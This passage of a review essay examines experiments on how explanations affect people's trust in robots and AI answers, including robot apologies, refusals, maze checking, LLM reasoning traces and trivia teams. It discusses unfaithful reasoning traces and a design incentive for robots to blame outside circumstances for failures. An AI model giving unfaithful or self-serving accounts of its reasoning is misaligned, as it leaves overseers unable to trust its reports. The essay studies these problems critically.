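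In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared the short message about the closest exit with a longer one that also described the emergency, the robot's knowledge of the building and its use of a camera to find an unblocked exit. The longer message was no more persuasive. Slightly fewer people followed the robot after reading it (39% compared with 42%), and evacuation took about seven seconds longer. The additional statements were no easier to check, so people spent more time reading without getting better evidence, which a photograph of the clear exit might have provided.

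### Apologies, changes of plan and refusals

A robot can try to regain trust after a failure without giving people anything to check. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two construction site tasks, delivering materials and counting bricks. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust fell sharply after the failure, and the apology restored 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

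Most of the recovery in trust came from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is fairly sensible, since an apology is little evidence of whether the next delivery will arrive. A person's overall trust score would still rise even though the robot had not become more reliable.

Explaining the failure doesn't always work better. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. It also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave different reasons. Blaming something outside the robot restored the most trust. If that holds generally, a designer who wants to maximise trust has an incentive to make the robot blame circumstances, and a person who can't inspect those circumstances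 has no basis for objecting.

Some departures from a plan aren't failures, and researchers designed model reconciliation for these cases. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied such departures in a virtual search and rescue task built in Minecraft. A member of the research team played a remote robot that sometimes departed from the plan. Depending on the condition, the robot always explained why, explained only when asked, or never explained. In another condition, participants also had training that encouraged them to ask for information.

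The training led to more communication than automatic explanations did, but not to better results. Teams performed best, and shared the most accurate picture of the situation, when the robot volunteered a moderate number of explanations. If a robot waits for questions, its teammate has to notice the surprise, think of the question and spend time asking it. Because the experiment measured teamwork, it can help designers decide how much a robot should explain, but it doesn't show whether the explanations made trust more accurate.

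Webb and colleagues studied what happens when a robot refuses to help. In their computer game, 38 people put out fires in a building alongside a robot, and some fires required both of them. Halfway through, the player called for help, but the robot didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building. The player couldn't see this. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come because it first had to help someone evacuate.

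| Average trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust at first fell by a similar amount in both groups. By the end, it had almost fully recovered among the players who had read the reason for the refusal, but only about halfway among the others. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and take longer to consider the reason for it. The robot also returned to help in both groups, which may have made the reason more believable.

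A longer questionnaire gave less clear results. Scores fell by 6.35 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who received a reason. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The difference in the ratings during the game is therefore the main evidence that the reason helped. That difference could come partly from tone, since "I'm busy" is a curt reply to someone facing a fire. Testing a polite refusal without a reason would have separated the two effects.

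The players could not check the reason when they received it. A robot that was stuck behind a door, or had ignored the call because of a software fault, could have sent the same message and might have regained just as much trust. The robot in this game deserved the regained trust only because its message was true. If it had also sent a picture of the person it was helping, players could have judged the refusal for themselves.

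## Experiments on judging answers from AI systems

In most experiments on explanations and reliance, a person reads a question and an AI system's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and decides whether to accept the answer. A robot's supervisor makes the same choice about a plan, so these experiments can help show which explanations let people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They also usually include many wrong answers, unlike many of the robot studies.

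The results may not fully carry over to robots. These experiments involve no moving machine, so a participant who makes a mistake loses no more than a small bonus or some points in a game. Each case also usually involves a single decision, whereas a supervisor can watch a robot and stop it halfway. Participants can often see the facts they need on the screen, such as every wall of a maze when they check a path through it. A supervisor outside a building can't see the rubble inside.

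### Twenty-nine results sorted by verifiability

Fok and Weld support their thesis about verifiability with a table of 29 results from published experiments. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). All five explanations that allowed verification produced complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those cases people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

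This split could reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations. Two of the three doubtful cases even come from an experiment that they helped to run. The split isn't a coincidence, since random labelling would put all five "verifiable" labels among the eight cases of complementary performance only about once in 2,100 tries.

Sorting the same results by type of explanation is one way to test for this, and it doesn't require deciding what people can verify.

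| Type of explanation | Results | Complementary performance | Also achieved with confidence scores alone | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weightings and image heatmaps | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Written rationales | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Path drawn through a maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the pattern still holds, since feature weightings and heatmaps never clearly succeeded, while written rationales often did. Fok and Weld classified four of the seven rationales as verifiable, and those are exactly the four that succeeded. That perfect match depends on their classifications, though. Two of the seven rationales accompanied multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld classified only the successful one as verifiable. It was interactive, which may justify the difference, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified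 both the same way.

The two groups differ in more than their explanations. Many of the feature weightings came with predictions about crime, income or loans, where chance partly decides the outcome. In many earlier experiments the AI was also far more accurate than the people, so a team of a person and the AI had little room to do better than the AI alone. The table therefore can't show that verifiability caused the successes.

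Larger reviews support the more pessimistic half of the thesis. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. They also cite an analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

### Making a maze harder to solve or to check

The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled how much effort checking took and preregistered most of their predictions. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither was much more accurate than the other.

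The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward for a right answer, then measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Change | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to an easy maze (10 by 10 squares) | No detectable change |
| Highlighted path added to a medium maze (25 by 25) | No detectable change |
| Highlighted path added to a hard maze (50 by 50) | Fell |
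| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium or hard maze | Fell |
| Bonus raised from 1 cent to 50 cents per hard maze | Fell |

At every size, written directions were no better than no explanation, even though they described the same path as the highlighting. This is strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, not just whether checking is possible. However, the people who read written directions joined the study later than those who saw highlighted paths, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

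The result for medium mazes went against the researchers' prediction. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for the path to save much effort. That may be right, but they don't specify in their theory how much effort an explanation has to save, so they could explain away almost any failed prediction in the same way. Measuring how long people take to solve and to check each maze would allow a stricter test.

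In a small follow-up, the researchers made the AI's mistakes more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the software had to detect the crossing to colour the path, so it could have withheld the answer instead. For a robot, a plan validator rejects illegal plans without needing the supervisor's attention.

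Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people were more accurate on hard mazes when the AI's answer came with a highlighted path than when they saw the answer alone. This comparison sets a lower standard than complementary performance.

These experiments found changes in reliance but provide little evidence about trust, which the researchers tried to hold steady. To do so, they never described the AI in human terms, didn't reveal its accuracy, and gave no feedback during the main test.

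### Answers that people can't check

People often can't check an AI system's answer at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

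Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The study had five groups of about 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, which a second model wrote afterwards. The fifth read arguments both for and against the answer.

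| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

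Palod and colleagues define false trust, shown in the last column, as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. But in their figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

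The figures also don't support their conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative. People who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones. Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for and against did.

The significance tests don't show whether traces helped, because they compare every other group with the one that read arguments for and against, and never compare the group that saw traces with the group that saw no explanation. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives p ≈ 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted, but it treats all judgments as independent. Each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is larger. On the fairest reading, traces may have helped a little, and the experiment provides no evidence that they made people accept more wrong answers.

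The trace group does show signs of persuasion, however. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The following results for the people who saw traces can be inferred from the published figures.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
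| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Most of the errors they caught were in cases where they found the trace unhelpful. The feeling of understanding may have made them less critical, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

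Even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have produced 50%.

### Whether reasoning traces are faithful

A reasoning trace may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated reasoning did not match what determined their answers. In other work they cite, models reached correct answers after traces that were meaningless to readers, and correct traces were only loosely associated with correct answers.

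Many users never see the full trace because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary, which another model may have written. Summaries leave out much of the detail that a reader could check. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the full trace includes a check of whether a mathematical shortcut is valid and a proof of it, but the summary shows only the shortcut being applied.

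People don't seem to detect unfaithful explanations by reading them. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw each answer on its own trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Participants in the exam experiment more often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses) than the trace (56.5%). The argument came from a model that had not produced the answer and had been told to defend it.

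An unfaithful trace may still be useful to a reader who can check each step of the mathematics, but it is more dangerous to one who can't and takes it as evidence that the model reasoned carefully.

### Arguments for and against

Asking a model to argue both sides is an older idea. Si and colleagues tried a similar method in a 2024 paper on fact-checking, and wrote in its title that language models help people verify claims "except when they are convincingly wrong". When an answer is wrong, an opposing argument might give the reader a hint of the error, which a one-sided argument for the answer does not.

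In the exam experiment, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 58.0% for those who read only the argument in favour (p = 0.017). People who read both sides also made more correct judgments than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032). They accepted fewer wrong answers than that group did (46.9% compared with 54.2%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.156). Palod and colleagues report 15 such tests, so results with p-values like these are suggestive at best.

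Part of the effect is probably that readers became more cautious about all answers. Compared with the one-sided argument, reading both sides cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. The model had to produce objections to every answer, including the right ones. For one correctly solved integral, it warned that the solver might have misapplied a symmetry rule or made an arithmetic slip. Neither had happened, but a reader who couldn't do the integral couldn't tell.

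Objections may even hurt people who don't need them. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation were right in 80% of their judgments, compared with 61.5% for those who read both sides. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time, those who read both sides did better, with 64% right compared with 47.4% for those who saw no explanation. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense if a list of possible errors makes people who were right doubt their answer and gives people who were unsure something to check.

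The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but the model was right 90% of the time instead of 50%. People shown traces would then judge 72% of answers correctly, and people shown arguments for and against would judge 66% correctly, but accepting every answer would be correct 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate model. They show how a method that makes people more sceptical can look good in an experiment where half the answers are wrong and then do harm in ordinary use. Such a method would still be worthwhile if wrongly accepting an answer did much more harm than wrongly rejecting one, as when a robot is about to lead someone into a fire.

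### Sources, quotations and agreement

An explanation can also point the reader to evidence outside itself. Palod and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered general knowledge questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or contradicted itself. A source lets readers check an answer elsewhere, and a contradiction shows them that at least one statement is false.

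Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied grounded explanations, which cite specific evidence, at two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the relevant questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then decided on a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
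|---|---|
| The team's own first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is complementary performance by a wide margin. The final answers beat a perfect choice between the two AI teammates. Sometimes the discussion produced a correct answer that neither the players nor the AI agents had given at first.

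It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because every team saw them. A researcher who watched recordings of the games noted why teams changed their answers. Agreement between the AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of the decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35%. Explanations accounted for only 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Trivia players can often recognise a right answer that they couldn't recall, so they may not have needed the explanations to verify it.

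Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one game, a team correctly switched answers because it trusted one agent's citation more than another's, even though the other agent had agreed with the team and reported higher confidence. This fits the idea that people need something to check. But Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, so agents that cite clues may be better at answering, or may cite more clues when the question is easy.

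Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. More superficial features, such as quotation marks and words shared with the question, best predicted the teams' choices. Only one feature, how well the explanation was based on the evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both. An agent that quoted the question at random might therefore persuade people without being right more often.

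Agreement also helped teams in some cases and hurt them in others. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AI teammates gave it, and 45% of the time when only one did. This resembles the finding that human groups usually adopt a right answer to a general knowledge question only if at least two members support it. But when one AI teammate repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from the other teammate 64.5% of the time.

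In the tournaments, agreement was often good evidence, because different people had built the agents and their strengths varied. In the used-car experiment, both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had made agreement uninformative, yet it still persuaded people. When the verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications conflicted, seeing the conflict made little difference. People rejected 46.7% of wrong advice if they could see it and 46.2% if they couldn't. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the conflict. Each written explanation justified one verdict, and none explained why the two differed.

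People in that experiment were also poor at choosing when to overrule the AI. They rejected its advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

### Warnings given in advance

A designer could also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain and an AI that classifies photographs of skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. Each participant looked at 15 cases, each with a cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced the AI.

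Beforehand, some participants saw no examples. Others saw high-confidence predictions from the AI, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with several measures of the AI's performance.

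The warning made little difference. It had no effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for people's prior tendency to trust AI. Case-by-case ratings in the warned group differed from those in the group without examples, but the match between ratings and the AI's performance changed in only some analyses. This is unsurprising, because people can't tell from a warning that the AI is sensitive to blurring which of 15 predictions is wrong, so the warning can at most correct their average trust.

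People also didn't become better calibrated as they went through the cases. Ventura and colleagues present this as evidence that experience doesn't always help, but participants never learned which predictions were right. They had only the AI's scores, a map and their own untrained judgment. Players in the trivia tournaments, who could see how their AI teammates performed from round to round, did improve. When the two AI agents disagreed on the hardest questions, the share of cases in which teams picked the correct agent rose from 27% to 75%.

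Ventura and colleagues also conclude that people noticed differences in the AI's performance. Their evidence is that each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated. Much of that figure may come from how they measured calibration. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so two people who saw different sets and gave identical ratings would be at different distances from the correct rating. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

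The experiment measured only what participants reported, and they never had to accept or reject a diagnosis. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that they may have treated them as the same question. An experiment in which participants decided whether to see a doctor, and later learned the correct diagnosis, would show whether a warning changes how much people rely on the system and whether they can learn when to heed the warning.
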